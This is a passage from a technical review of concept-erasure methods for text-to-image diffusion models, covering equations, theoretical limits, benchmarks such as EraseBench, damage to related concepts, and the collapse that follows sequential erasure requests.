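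Whether a concept has **a stable direction** depends partly on where the method acts. The value vectors that CARE edits come from text alone, so they change with the surrounding words but not between denoising steps. PARSE averages concept differences over many steps and random seeds, which represents a concept well only if its direction varies little across them. Wang and colleagues' editing procedure avoids this assumption by recalculating the subspace at every step, which requires extra network passes. CoreUnlearn makes a related assumption when it sorts components by their response to noise.

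A concept's relation to its neighbours may change during denoising. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, measured the share of a concept's activations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 that lie close to those of related concepts. For "castle", with neighbours such as "palace" and "fortress", the share was 77 percent at step 10 of 50, 27 percent at step 25 and 20 percent at step 40. For "horse", it stayed between 80 and 84 percent. An edit to "castle" that acts early in denoising may therefore affect "palace" more than one that acts later, though the measurement doesn't test this.

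### Detecting a concept in the prompt

*Semantic Surgery* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) relies on a different kind of separability. Its method leaves the weights unchanged and subtracts the target concept from the text embedding before denoising begins, so it needs to detect whether a prompt contains that concept.

With $e$ for the prompt's complete sequence of token embeddings, $e_c$ for the target's and $e_\varnothing$ for the empty prompt's, the target's direction is $\Delta e = e_c - e_\varnothing$. Xiong and colleagues calculate the cosine similarity $\alpha$ between $e$ and $\Delta e$. They assume that some threshold $\beta$ and margin $m$ exist such that

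$$P(\alpha \ge \beta+m \mid \text{target present}) \ge 1-\delta, \qquad P(\alpha \le \beta-m \mid \text{target absent}) \ge 1-\delta$$

for a small $\delta$. A smooth step function then converts the similarity into an estimate of the target's presence, and the method subtracts that share of the direction:

$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha-\beta)/\gamma}}, \qquad e' = e - \hat\rho\,\Delta e$$

The parameter $\gamma$ controls how sharp the step is. If the margin is 0.05 and the developer accepts an error of 0.05 in $\hat\rho$, the formula in the paper gives $\gamma = 0.05/\ln 19 \approx 0.017$. A prompt at $\beta + 0.05$ then loses 95 percent of the target's direction, and one at $\beta - 0.05$ loses 5 percent.

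To test the assumption, Xiong and colleagues compared the similarities of prompts with and without the target. They report that the two distributions are well separated and use them to choose the threshold. The result depends on which prompts count as lacking the target. If 2 percent of those prompts name a closely related concept and $\delta$ is 0.02, the assumption could hold even if the method misclassified all of that 2 percent as containing the target.

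Detecting a concept doesn't guarantee clean removal. A threshold could recognise "buck" perfectly even though sex and species interact in the image. Subtraction also depends on embeddings behaving like word analogies, so that subtracting the target's direction from a prompt's embedding leaves roughly the embedding of the same prompt without the target.

Two extensions of the method address cases where these assumptions fail. Subtracting separate directions for "gull" and "sparrow" removes their shared bird features twice and visibly damages the image, so Xiong and colleagues encode both names in one prompt and subtract a single combined direction. The denoising network can also generate a target that the edited text no longer contains. They therefore add an optional image detector, which triggers a second, stronger subtraction if it finds the target in the finished image.

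### When text and image tokens mix

Text-only layers are the requirement that newer models make hardest to meet. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 replace the older network with a transformer that processes text and image tokens together. As Fan and colleagues explain, FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers. It joins the queries and keys of both kinds of token and calculates attention over the combined sequence:

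$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\begin{bmatrix} Q_{\text{text}} \\ Q_{\text{image}} \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} K_{\text{text}} \\ K_{\text{image}} \end{bmatrix}^{\!\top}\right)$$

The text tokens can now take in information from the image tokens, so after the first such layer their features depend on the noisy image. In Stable Diffusion, SepME has to satisfy $E_j\,\Delta W = 0$ for one fixed embedding $E_j$. In a later layer of FLUX, the same guarantee would require

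$$H_j(x_t,t)\,\Delta W = 0 \quad \text{for every } x_t \text{ and } t$$

where $H_j$ holds the text features for prompt $j$ in that layer. Across all possible noisy images, these features may well span the whole space, and then only $\Delta W = 0$ would remain.

A developer can still edit the text before the model combines it with the image, as the double-projection method does in FLUX's embedding layers. Fan and colleagues instead tried zeroing the attention to the target's tokens. This worked for simple prompts, but misspellings such as "Nikke" for "Nike" brought the target back.

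Their full method trains small added modules with a version of ESD's loss and limits the damage at each training step. With $L_e$ for the erasure loss, $L_p$ for the preservation loss and $\tau$ for the tolerated rate of increase in $L_p$, the direction of the step is

$$d = \nabla L_e + \lambda\,\nabla L_p, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{-\nabla L_p\cdot\nabla L_e-\tau}{\|\nabla L_p\|^2}\right)$$

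The second term applies only when the erasure would raise the preservation loss faster than $\tau$ allows. To save computation, Fan and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ from the change in the loss. The method works in any architecture but, like the prediction penalties in the previous section, it protects only what the preservation loss measures.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, avoid choosing a layer by comparing finished images. With $F_\theta(x_T,c)$ for the image that the model generates from starting noise $x_T$ and prompt $c$, their loss is

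$$\|F_\theta(x_T,c)-F_{\theta_0}(x_T,\varnothing)\|^2 + \beta\,\|F_\theta(x_T,r)-F_{\theta_0}(x_T,r)\|^2$$

The first term makes the target prompt produce what the original model generates for an empty prompt, and the second keeps images for retained prompts the same. Training adjusts a mask that switches individual neurons off, and the gradients pass back through all the generation steps.

The table shows how often the target remained recognisable in FLUX, in percent.

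| Method | Guns, knives and drugs | Film and comic characters | Art styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 100 | 37 |
| ESD | 78 | 81 | 4 |
| Concept Ablation | 90 | 11 | 8 |
| Adversarial Preservation | 81 | 80 | 20 |
| Minimalist Concept Erasure | 43 | 10 | 1 |

The older methods mostly failed on objects. Concept Ablation removed the characters but raised FID from 40.4 to 96.5, which suggests heavy damage to image quality. The minimalist method raised it only to 44.4. The styles are a weak test, because the classifier recognised only 37 percent of them in the original model's images. Zhang and colleagues also change both the loss and the trained parameters, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the older methods' failure comes from the architecture.

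FLUX also uses a different text encoder, T5, whose embeddings have 256 rows of 4,096 numbers, about 18 times as many numbers as CLIP's. Fan and colleagues found that the words closest to "nude" in T5's vocabulary were "lean", "deer" and "girl", so a developer can't rely on similarity between single words to choose a retained set.

Similarity between whole prompts seems more reliable. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, the nearest concepts in T5 were sensible, such as "puppy" for "dog", and by the paper's measure, the regions of related concepts didn't overlap. In the CLIP embeddings of SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, nine of ten concepts overlapped completely with others. T5 may keep concepts further apart than CLIP does, but the image network can still mix them afterwards. The paper's measure couldn't show whether this happens in FLUX, because it gave an overlap of nearly 100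 percent even for unrelated concepts such as airplanes and teapots.

### Do theorems limit what erasure can achieve?

Several theorems describe limits on concept erasure, but most concern a fixed set of representations with labels, such as word embeddings labelled by gender. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest change that removes all correlation between a representation $x$ and a label $a$. If the labels are known, it is

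$$x' = x - \Sigma_{xa}\,\Sigma_{aa}^{+}\,(a-\mathbb{E}[a])$$

where $\Sigma_{xa}$ is the covariance between representation and label and $\Sigma_{aa}$ is the covariance of the label with itself. The formula subtracts what a linear regression on the label predicts. All groups then have the same average representation, and no linear classifier can tell them apart.

*MidSteer* (2026) connects this result to generative models. It proves that steering, which removes a concept's direction from a model's activations, is a special case of LEACE when the activations have zero mean, unit variance and no correlations. The guarantee still covers only linear classifiers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a nonlinear predictor may recover the concept. For example, if one group has the values −1 and +1 equally often and the other always has 0, both averages are 0, but the absolute value separates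 the groups perfectly. The later layers of a denoising network are nonlinear and could also recover the concept, so LEACE doesn't guarantee that it disappears from the images.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) covers nonlinear predictors as well. If the edited representation $x'$ contains no information about the concept $a$, the information it retains about the original satisfies

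$$I(x';x) \le H(x\mid a)$$

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about $x$ that remains once $a$ is known. With eight equally likely representations, four in each of two groups, the original representation contains three bits of information, and perfect erasure can keep at most two.

We can learn little from this limit about spillover in image models. For a target that makes up 1 percent of the data, the unavoidable loss is only about 0.08 bits, and the theorem doesn't determine which retained concepts lose information. The theorem also assumes that no representation belongs to two groups, which excludes the overlap that makes erasure difficult.

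*Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) claims that the minimum damage from erasing a concept grows with its entanglement with other concepts. It argues that a model has limited capacity, so removing a concept changes weights that other prompts also use. But changing shared weights doesn't necessarily change every output that depends on them. For example, SepME's increments alter such weights but leave the predictions for the listed prompts unchanged.

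*You Can't Have It Both Ways* gives a more explicit theorem. It considers the activations at one layer and one denoising step, and defines the overlap $\kappa$ as the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy, allowing a small distance between them. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target, and let $\gamma$ be the average change in activations for prompts about other concepts. Then

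$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

If $\kappa$ is positive, no method can erase the target perfectly and leave all other activations unchanged.

The theorem makes two main assumptions. The first is that the probability of drawing a concept changes by at most $L$ times the change in activations. The second is that a robust erasure must move every activation in the target's region by some minimum distance. The argument is that if other concepts occupy part of that region, their activations must move too.

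The step from the overlap to $\gamma$ needs more support. The overlap is a share of the target's region, while $\gamma$ is an average over prompts for all other concepts. Ponies might cover most of the horse region and still account for a tiny share of those prompts. The full proof adds a regularity assumption, and the bound is only as general as the assumption that links these two shares.

The measured overlaps also depend on what counts as another concept. The paper estimates $\kappa$ at 0.81 for "horse", and "mare" alone accounts for 0.78. Mares are horses, so a model that never draws a horse can't draw a mare either. The neighbours for "dog" are "puppy", "labrador", "husky", "beagle" and "retriever", all of them dogs. The overlap with "horse" is lower for animals that are not horses (0.41 for donkeys, 0.30 for zebras and 0.22 for mules). Much of the conflict therefore comes from asking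 the model to erase a concept but keep instances of it, and the conflict between different concepts is smaller than the estimates of $\kappa$ suggest.

The paper's closest numerical test uses STEREO, an erasure method trained against attempts to recover the target. If STEREO operates exactly at the bound, dividing $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)$ by the measured change in the neighbours' activations should give the same $L$ for every target. The results for five targets lie between 0.0032 and 0.0035, but this agreement depends on combining $\kappa$ from a middle layer of the network with the change in activations from a later one. With the $\kappa$ values the paper reports for that later layer, $L$ ranges from 0.0015 for "cat" to 0.0050 for "castle".

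## Do erasures spare related concepts in practice?

Many of the retention tests described so far use concepts largely unrelated to the target, so they can miss damage to closely related ones. Evaluations increasingly test these related concepts, according to *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026).

### EraseBench

In *Erasing More Than Intended*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) built EraseBench to measure the damage that erasing a concept does to related concepts. They used a language model and the ImageNet hierarchy to find concepts close to each target, then checked by hand that image generators could draw them. The benchmark has over 100 concepts and covers four kinds of relation.

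| Relation | Example of a target | Concepts that should survive |
|---|---|---|
| Visual similarity | Cat | Tiger, cheetah, lynx, panther |
| Artistic style | Van Gogh | Cézanne, Émile Bernard |
| Subset and superset | Goldfish | Guppy, clownfish |
| Binomial pair | Sun | Moon |

The third label is misleading, because guppies and goldfish are siblings, like most of the concepts in this group, and neither category includes the other. (The list for "emerald" includes "violin", presumably by mistake.) Most targets also have paraphrases that the erasure should remove, such as "kitten" for "cat". For an artist, the paraphrase describes the style without naming the artist.

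Amara and colleagues erased each target from Stable Diffusion with five methods: ESD, UCE, MACE, Receler and AdvUnlearn. AdvUnlearn trains the model against adversarial prompts and uses general captions to preserve image quality. For every concept, they generated ten images from each of more than ten prompts and classified the images with CLIP. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Erased objects | Similar objects | Erased artists | Similar artists | Other half of a pair |
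|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 22.8 | 57.5 |

UCE did the least damage to related concepts, but it also left the most target objects and artists recognisable. The other four methods lowered accuracy on similar objects by about 20 points. Receler lowered accuracy on the siblings in the third group even further, from 92.1 to 36.7 percent.

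Erasing artists damaged similar concepts more than erasing objects did. Dividing the loss on similar concepts by the loss on the target gives a rough measure of spillover per unit of erasure. This ratio is roughly 1.5 to 3 times as high for artists in all five methods. For MACE, it is 0.26 for objects and 0.38 for artists, and for Receler it is 0.25 and 0.73. The difference fits the expectation that one style is hard to separate from another.

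Distant concepts showed none of this damage. In the detailed results for cats, goats and seals, CLIP recognised every image of a hot-air balloon or a house after every erasure. But when Receler erased "cat", accuracy on tigers fell from 100 to 27 percent.

Erasure can also lower the quality of images that remain recognisable. Amara and colleagues used a model trained on human ratings to score how free the images were of visible distortions. Erasing "cat" with UCE lowered this score from 87.7 to 72.4, about the same as with MACE and AdvUnlearn, although UCE had preserved accuracy much better. Eleven people also compared 50 pairs of images of retained concepts, one from the original model and one from the model edited with UCE. They judged the original model's images to have better quality and fewer distortions.

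The accuracies for single concepts are noisy. CLIP recognised 53 percent of the original model's seals, but 74 percent after UCE was used to erase them. The setup also doesn't show each method at its best. Where a method needed an anchor, Amara and colleagues used the empty prompt, which Bui and colleagues found more damaging than a closely related concept. The methods also kept their default lists of concepts to retain, which were not designed for these neighbouring concepts.

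To test whether a better list of retained concepts would help, Amara and colleagues erased "cat" while adding similar animals to the list one at a time. Images of the similar animals improved, although some distortions remained. But cats began to reappear as the list grew. The evidence consists of sample images, but the result is plausible because each similar animal on the list further constrains the edit.

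### Lookalikes that FID misses

Some related concepts share only a shape or a setting with the erased one. For example, people hold up and point a camera much as they would a gun. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong et al., 2026) proposes a score called Morpho-Contextual Concept Preservation (MCP), which measures how well the edited model can still draw such concepts.

The score was developed alongside TICoE, an erasure method that learns from both text and images. Methods that use pictures of the target can suppress whatever those pictures have in common, including shapes and poses that other objects share. TICoE trains with ESD's loss on random mixtures of many prompts for the target, and adds image features at several scales to help the model distinguish the target from its lookalikes.

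The next table shows the results of erasing "gun". The FID column uses general COCO captions and real photographs. The last three columns give MCP in percent. Co-Erasing is an earlier method that also uses images.

| Method | FID | Phone | Camera | Umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 98.0 | 92.5 | 96.3 |
| ESD | 31.8 | 79.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 |
| UCE | 35.6 | 93.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 34.5 | 91.8 | 85.7 | 92.6 |
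| SPM | 33.4 | 89.6 | 86.4 | 90.7 |
| Co-Erasing | 35.9 | 53.1 | 39.7 | 55.6 |
| TICoE | 30.9 | 95.9 | 92.1 | 96.3 |

FID barely measures how well these lookalikes survive erasure. UCE and Co-Erasing have nearly the same FID, but cameras score 87.3 percent after UCE and 39.7 percent after Co-Erasing. ESD has the second-best FID and the second-worst score for cameras. As in PARSE's tests, the COCO captions rarely mention the related concepts.

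TICoE has the best scores, but its lead over UCE on cameras may be only three images. Most of the camera scores are exact multiples of 1/63, which suggests a test set of 63 images. One of the published camera prompts describes a portrait of a woman and doesn't mention a camera. The gap between UCE and Co-Erasing would be 30 images, which is too large for these problems to explain.

### Neighbours that the method never sees

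A developer can improve a method's retention score on a known list of related concepts by training on that list. To prevent this, *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) tested retention only on concepts that no method saw during training. Methods that need a list of concepts to retain received the anchor concept instead.

Their own method, PPAA, edits the key and value layers. Like Concept Ablation, it needs a general anchor, such as "person" for Barack Obama, but it doesn't try to turn the target fully into the anchor. For a target embedding $t$, an anchor embedding $a$, original weights $W_0$ and edited weights $W$, the two main losses are

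$$L_{\text{push}} = \max\big(\cos(tW,\,tW_0) - m_{\text{push}},\; 0\big)$$

$$L_{\text{pull}} = \max\left(m_{\text{pull}} - \frac{\cos(tW,\,aW_0)}{\cos(tW_0,\,aW_0)},\; 0\right)$$

The first loss turns the target's output away from its original direction until the cosine between the two falls to $m_{\text{push}}$, where the loss becomes zero. With $m_{\text{push}} = 0.4$, for example, this happens after a turn of about 66 degrees. Because a cosine always lies between −1 and 1, the margin is easier to reuse across concepts than SepME's threshold $\tau$.

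The second loss keeps some of the target's similarity to the anchor, so that an edited Obama still looks like a person. It uses a ratio because this similarity varies between targets, from 0.13 to 0.88 across 50 celebrities. With $m_{\text{pull}} = 0.4$, each target must keep 40 percent of its starting similarity, which is between 0.05 and 0.35 for these celebrities. Two more terms preserve the anchor's output and the empty-prompt prediction.

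None of these losses involves the neighbours, so PPAA, like early stopping in the two-embedding example, should help most where other methods push the target further than necessary.

Chatthee and colleagues erased four celebrities and four artistic styles, one at a time. After each erasure, they generated 25 images for each of 50 other celebrities or 50 other styles and measured their distance from the original model's images with CMMD, an alternative to FID that gives more stable estimates. They varied $m_{\text{push}}$ to trace the trade-off between erasure and retention. They chose the other settings using a separate group of celebrities, so those settings weren't tuned to the test. For both celebrities and styles, no competing method erased more and preserved more than PPAA at the same time.

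The paper gives exact figures only for nudity and for FLUX. After nudity was erased, CMMD on general captions was 1.4 for PPAA, 4.1 for UCE, 13.9 for ESD and 139.5 for STEREO, though STEREO resists attempts to recover the target much better than the others. When three targets were erased from FLUX, they remained recognisable 1 percent of the time with PPAA, 33 percent with UCE and 0 percent with ESD. CMMD was 240 for PPAA, 268 for UCE and 1,512 for ESD.

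The test strictly hides the retained concepts, but the styles aren't especially close to the targets. Chatthee and colleagues sampled 50 artists at random from an existing list, and all their names begin with A. They include photographers and the manga artist Akira Toriyama, whose work looks nothing like Van Gogh's. EraseBench tests fewer artists per target but chooses them for their similarity to it, so a method could do well on one test and badly on the other.

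### When one word defines the concept

An erasure can also remove too little. After AdvUnlearn erased "cat" in EraseBench, CLIP recognised 19 percent of the images for "cat" but 87 percent of those for "kitten". After ESD erased an artist, accuracy was 15.1 percent for prompts with the artist's name and 61.9 percent for prompts that described the style instead.

In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) attribute such failures to defining a target by a single keyword. They also argue that a keyword overlaps more with neighbouring concepts than a full description does, so erasing it causes more spillover. Their remedy is to train on many short scenes. Instead of pairing "Barack Obama" with the anchor "a man", the developer pairs "Barack Obama waving" with "a man waving", and so on for about 20 scenes. Because the scene appears on both sides, training only has to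 change what distinguishes Obama from other men.

This doesn't work directly for methods such as UCE that edit the attention layers, because the edit then suppresses "waving" as well. For these, Pham and colleagues mix a tiny amount of other embeddings into the target's tokens. With $t_i$ for the embedding of a target token and $c_i$ for the token in the same position of a context prompt, the new embedding is

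$$t_i' = \alpha\,t_i + (1-\alpha)\,\overline{c_i}$$

where the bar means the average over all the context prompts and $\alpha = 0.999$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, other celebrities deteriorated much more.

To test this, they erased ten celebrities at once with five methods, first using keywords and then varied prompts. A vision-language model rated how closely the images resembled the celebrity in the prompt, on a scale converted to percentages. The table lists the score with keywords first, then the score with varied prompts. ACE is another fine-tuning method.

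| Method | Erased celebrities | 15 other celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.78 → 5.50 | 31.68 → 46.15 |
| UCE | 4.48 → 2.83 | 31.42 → 24.40 |
| Adversarial Preservation | 13.55 → 6.10 | 14.97 → 51.15 |
| AGE | 18.84 → 12.59 | 6.98 → 12.59 |
| ACE | 29.45 → 13.53 | 76.72 → 75.05 |

Erasure improved with every method. Pham and colleagues say retention consistently improved too, but by this measure it got worse for UCE and slightly worse for ACE. The two final figures for AGE are identical, so one may be a copying error. The largest gain in retention, for Adversarial Preservation, is big enough to matter despite these doubts. For the video game character Mario, however, varied prompts made erasure worse with UCE and ACE.

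When Li and colleagues tested TICoE, they found that extra wordings can also increase spillover. They gave every method the same bank of prompts for "gun" and repeated the test. UCE then left 2 percent of guns recognisable instead of 8 percent, but its MCP score fell from 87.3 to 39.7 percent. SPM's fell from 86.4 to 63.5 percent. (These scores appear to be for cameras, because two other methods have exactly the same values as in the earlier camera test.) Pham and colleagues' method pairs each scene with a matching anchor, which may explain why their results conflict with these. Erasing "a gun on a table" without an anchor such as "an object on a table" may also affect what the prompt shares with pictures of cameras.

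Even with varied training prompts, an erased concept can still appear when the user never names it. Pham and colleagues wrote prompts that evoke Mario without mentioning him. After erasure with Adversarial Preservation, the images scored 38.1 percent for resemblance to him, and varied training prompts reduced this only to 33.8 percent. The gain may have been small because the training scenes all contain the target's name.

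An erased concept can also remain in the weights after it disappears from ordinary images. Pham and colleagues attacked the model after the ten-celebrity erasure by adding noise during generation, and resemblance to the erased celebrities rose to 39.6 percent with keyword training and 14.9 percent with varied prompts. Researchers have found that erased concepts can return when someone fine-tunes the model, which suggests that many erasures suppress a concept without removing what the model learned about it.

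### Erasing relatives as a group

When several related concepts must all be erased, a developer can make use of their overlap. In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a language model to group the targets under broader parent concepts, such as macaws and bald eagles under "bird" and celebrities under "person". Each group shares one weight increment, trained to reduce the image's attention to any of the group's members.

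The concept most at risk is the parent, the broader category that the targets belong to, such as "bird". When Tu and colleagues erased 30 kinds of bird or 30 celebrities with earlier methods such as SPM and MACE, the models could no longer draw coherent birds or people. Their method, SuPLoRA, builds each increment from fixed directions like SepME, but chooses them to protect the parent rather than the other targets. It uses five directions perpendicular to the main directions of the parent's embeddings, so the increment hardly changes the output for "bird".

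Tu and colleagues end by using a least-squares fit to merge the increments for all the groups into one set of weights. The fit doesn't enforce the constraint, so merging may weaken the parent's protection.

They tested the method by erasing 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four pornographic concepts together, then generating images of 100 other celebrities and 100 other objects. The table gives accuracies in percent, and the last column shows how well images of the parent concepts match their prompts according to CLIP.

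| Method | Erased celebrities | Erased objects | Other celebrities | Other objects | Parents, CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 9.9 | 7.8 | 73.6 | 47.9 | 24.8 |
| SPM | 10.0 | 65.0 | 78.5 | 63.5 | 26.0 |
| MACE | 6.3 | 9.2 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 25.5 |
| SuPLoRA | 7.5 | 4.2 | 83.4 | 65.0 | 26.1 |

SuPLoRA preserved the most. MACE was the only method that erased the celebrities better, and the difference was small. SPM preserved almost as much as SuPLoRA but left most of the target objects recognisable.

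The grouping itself contributed little to these results. When Tu and colleagues gave every target its own increment but kept the parent's protection, average accuracy on retained concepts fell only from 72.9 to 72.5 percent and erasure hardly changed. The size of the increments rose from 7.1 to 28.5 megabytes, so grouping mainly saves storage.

Protecting the parent matters more, but perhaps for a different reason than Tu and colleagues give. An ordinary increment of the same rank, with all its parameters free to change, scored 25.19 for the parent concepts. Fixing five random directions raised this to 26.08, and choosing them perpendicular to the parent raised it only to 26.21. Most of the gain therefore came from limiting the edit to a few fixed directions rather than from making them perpendicular to the parent.

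Because the group shares an increment, the owner can't restore one member alone, as with G-CiRs. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well for targets with little in common.

### Is some spillover correct?

Some damage to related concepts is arguably a sign of success, because a model that has fully lost Van Gogh's style should also be worse at close imitations of it. The cats that reappeared in EraseBench support this view, since the features needed to draw a panther also help to draw a cat.

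The reply is right about prompts that describe the target. Erasing "cat" should change the output for "kitten", and EraseBench already counts that change as correct. The benchmark is less convincing where it lists "weapon" as a concept that should survive the erasure of "gun". Many of the original model's images for "weapon" probably show guns, and an edited model should draw something else for that prompt, such as a sword.

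The reply is weaker for other named artists. George and colleagues judge an erasure against a model trained without the target's images. That model would still have been trained on Cézanne's paintings, so it should still be able to imitate his style, even if the results differ a little. If the original model sometimes produces a Van Gogh when prompted for "Cézanne", an accurate classifier would already count that image as a failure, so removing it shouldn't lower Cézanne's score.

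The reply doesn't apply to lookalikes or distortions. It doesn't explain why a model should forget umbrellas when guns are erased, as often happened with Co-Erasing, or why a tiger should have misshapen limbs after "cat" is erased.

The differences between methods also suggest that much of the spillover is avoidable. In EraseBench, MACE and AdvUnlearn removed artists' styles about equally well when the prompt only described them, with accuracies of 36.7 and 37.4 percent. AdvUnlearn did somewhat better when the prompt named the artist, leaving 14.5 percent recognisable compared with 20.2 percent for MACE. But accuracy on similar artists was 49.2 percent after MACE and only 27.4 percent after AdvUnlearn. A six-point gain in erasure is unlikely to require losing another 22 points on similar artists.

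## What happens when erasure requests arrive one after another?

Most of the tests described so far erase the targets in a single edit and then measure the damage. A developer who receives requests over several months has to edit a model that already contains the earlier edits, which is called *sequential erasure*. Each new edit has to remove the new target, keep the earlier targets erased and leave everything else unchanged.

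### Twelve requests in a row

Lee and colleagues built a benchmark for successive erasure requests on UnlearnCanvas, an existing test suite. UnlearnCanvas provides a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model that can generate 60 styles and 20 kinds of object, and classifiers that recognise them. Before any erasure, the classifiers recognise over 98 percent of the images.

Lee and colleagues erased 12 randomly chosen styles in one series and 12 objects in another. Both series use the same retained concepts, 12 other styles and the remaining eight objects. The test prompts combine a style with an object, as in "A cat image in Van Gogh style", with five images per combination, so each erased style gets 40 test images and each erased object gets 60.

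The benchmark has two retention scores. After a style erasure, in-domain retention is the accuracy on other styles, and cross-domain retention is the accuracy on objects. After an object erasure, the roles are reversed.

Lee and colleagues tested Concept Ablation and EraseDiff, a later method that treats erasing and retaining as two nested optimisation problems. Both did well on the first request. After a few more requests, both retention scores fell sharply, and by the twelfth the model no longer produced meaningful images. *Continuous Concepts Removal in Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also reports that existing methods work poorly when a developer has to keep removing concepts.

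The erasure score stayed high throughout, but this means little once the model has collapsed, because a ruined image also counts as a successful erasure.

Joint erasure avoids most of the collapse. At each request, the developer goes back to the original weights and erases all the targets so far in one edit. This preserved much more, especially across domains, but the developer has to repeat the earlier erasures every time. The table shows how many training steps Concept Ablation needed to reach 99 percent erasure accuracy. The last column, calculated from the one before it, gives the total steps for a developer who starts again at every request.

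| Targets so far | Sequential, total steps | Joint, steps in this run | Joint, total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 700 | 400 | 700 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 1,300 | 700 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 1,900 | 1,300 | 3,500 |
| 6 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 5,600 |

The paper calls the third column cumulative, but a running total can't fall from 800 to 700. Erasing six targets jointly takes no longer than six sequential edits, so a developer who can batch requests would avoid much of the extra work.

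### Drift away from the original weights

To explain the collapse, Lee and colleagues measured how far the weights had moved from their original values. After the first request, the distance was similar for sequential and joint erasure. As more requests arrived, it grew quickly with sequential erasure and hardly at all with joint erasure. When they erased each concept separately from the original model, each edit moved the weights about as far as erasing many concepts jointly.

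In the first version of this comparison, only the joint runs stopped early, so the sequential runs might have drifted further because they trained for longer. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with early stopping for both. By the sixth request, the joint and sequential models had each taken 2,100 steps, but the sequential model had still drifted much further.

If each edit to the weights has length 1, twelve perpendicular edits add up to a length of about 3.5, and twelve in the same direction add up to 12. A joint edit for all the targets has a length close to 1, so it probably uses the same weight changes to erase several of them. The comparison between SepME's separate increments and joint edits also suggested this.

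Lee and colleagues use the Taylor bound from the section on weight penalties to link this drift to lost retention. The bound's second term grows with the square of the distance from the original weights, so a twelvefold increase in distance makes the term 144 times larger. This would explain why one erasure does little harm but a dozen ruin the model.

Besides ignoring the direction of the edit, the bound is least reliable after many edits, when it matters most. Lee and colleagues estimated that the curvature was tiny for small random changes to the weights but higher for larger ones. An expansion that uses the curvature at the original weights may therefore describe one edit well but underestimate the damage after twelve. Random changes could also miss the steep directions that an actual erasure follows.

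Another experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests why the collapse seems sudden. They moved gradually from the original weights to the edited ones and tested the model along the way. Accuracy on the target stayed near 100 percent for most of the path, then dropped abruptly to zero. Their explanation is that erasure is all or nothing. In SepME's threshold tests, however, accuracy on Van Gogh fell in several steps, so the drop isn't always this sharp.

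If retained concepts also disappear at a threshold, damage can build up without showing in the accuracy scores. Suppose a retained style disappears once its output has shifted by 0.6, and each erasure shifts it by 0.25. The style is lost at the third request if all the shifts point the same way, and at the sixth if they are perpendicular to each other. A test after the first request would show no loss in either case.

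### Three ways to limit the drift

Lee and colleagues then added several regularizers to the existing methods. The first is a weight penalty. At request $n$, with target $c_n$, the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{erase}}(\theta, c_n) + \lambda\,\|\theta-\theta_{n-1}\|_p^p$$

With $p=1$, the penalty favours changing few weights, and with $p=2$ it spreads the change over many. It measures distance from the previous model $\theta_{n-1}$ rather than the original, so it shrinks each step without directly limiting the total change. Twelve small steps in one direction can still add up to a large drift. Penalising distance from the original weights would limit the total, but would also pull the model back towards weights that can still generate the earlier targets.

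The second regularizer is selective fine-tuning, which lets training change only the most important $k$ percent of the weights. The importance of weight $i$ is

$$\left|\frac{\partial L_{\text{erase}}}{\partial\theta_i}\;\theta_i\right|$$

which estimates how much the erasure loss would change if the weight were set to zero. Elastic weight consolidation, by contrast, protects the weights that matter for what the model should keep. Selective fine-tuning looks only at the erasure, so it may select weights that retained concepts also need.

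The third approach, model merging, avoids editing an already edited model. The developer erases each concept separately from the original weights, keeps only the largest changes in each resulting model, and averages them. Lee and colleagues use an existing merging procedure, TIES-Merging. The merged model stays close to the original because each separately edited model does.

But averaging also weakens the individual edits. In a plain average over twelve models, a weight that only one of them changed would keep a twelfth of its change. If erasure requires a change above some threshold, the target could return, so a developer should retest all earlier targets after each merge.

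All three approaches reduced the drift and improved both retention scores for Concept Ablation, and merging worked best overall. This supports the idea that drift causes the collapse, although each regularizer also affects which weights change and how strongly the model erases.

Cross-domain retention was higher than in-domain retention with all of them. In a benchmark that combines styles and objects freely, style and subject are nearly independent in the sense of causal separability. The concepts that degrade most are again other values of the variable the developer is editing.

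### Projecting the gradient away from related concepts

Erasing a style does the most damage to the styles whose text embeddings are closest to its own. Lee and colleagues found this by erasing "Abstractionism". The outputs of the key and value layers also changed more for styles with more similar embeddings.

Lee and colleagues argue that such distortion is inevitable because a linear layer maps nearby embeddings to nearby outputs. For an edit $\Delta W$, a target embedding $t$ and a retained embedding $r$, the corresponding inequality is

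$$\|t\,\Delta W - r\,\Delta W\| \le \|\Delta W\|\,\|t-r\|$$

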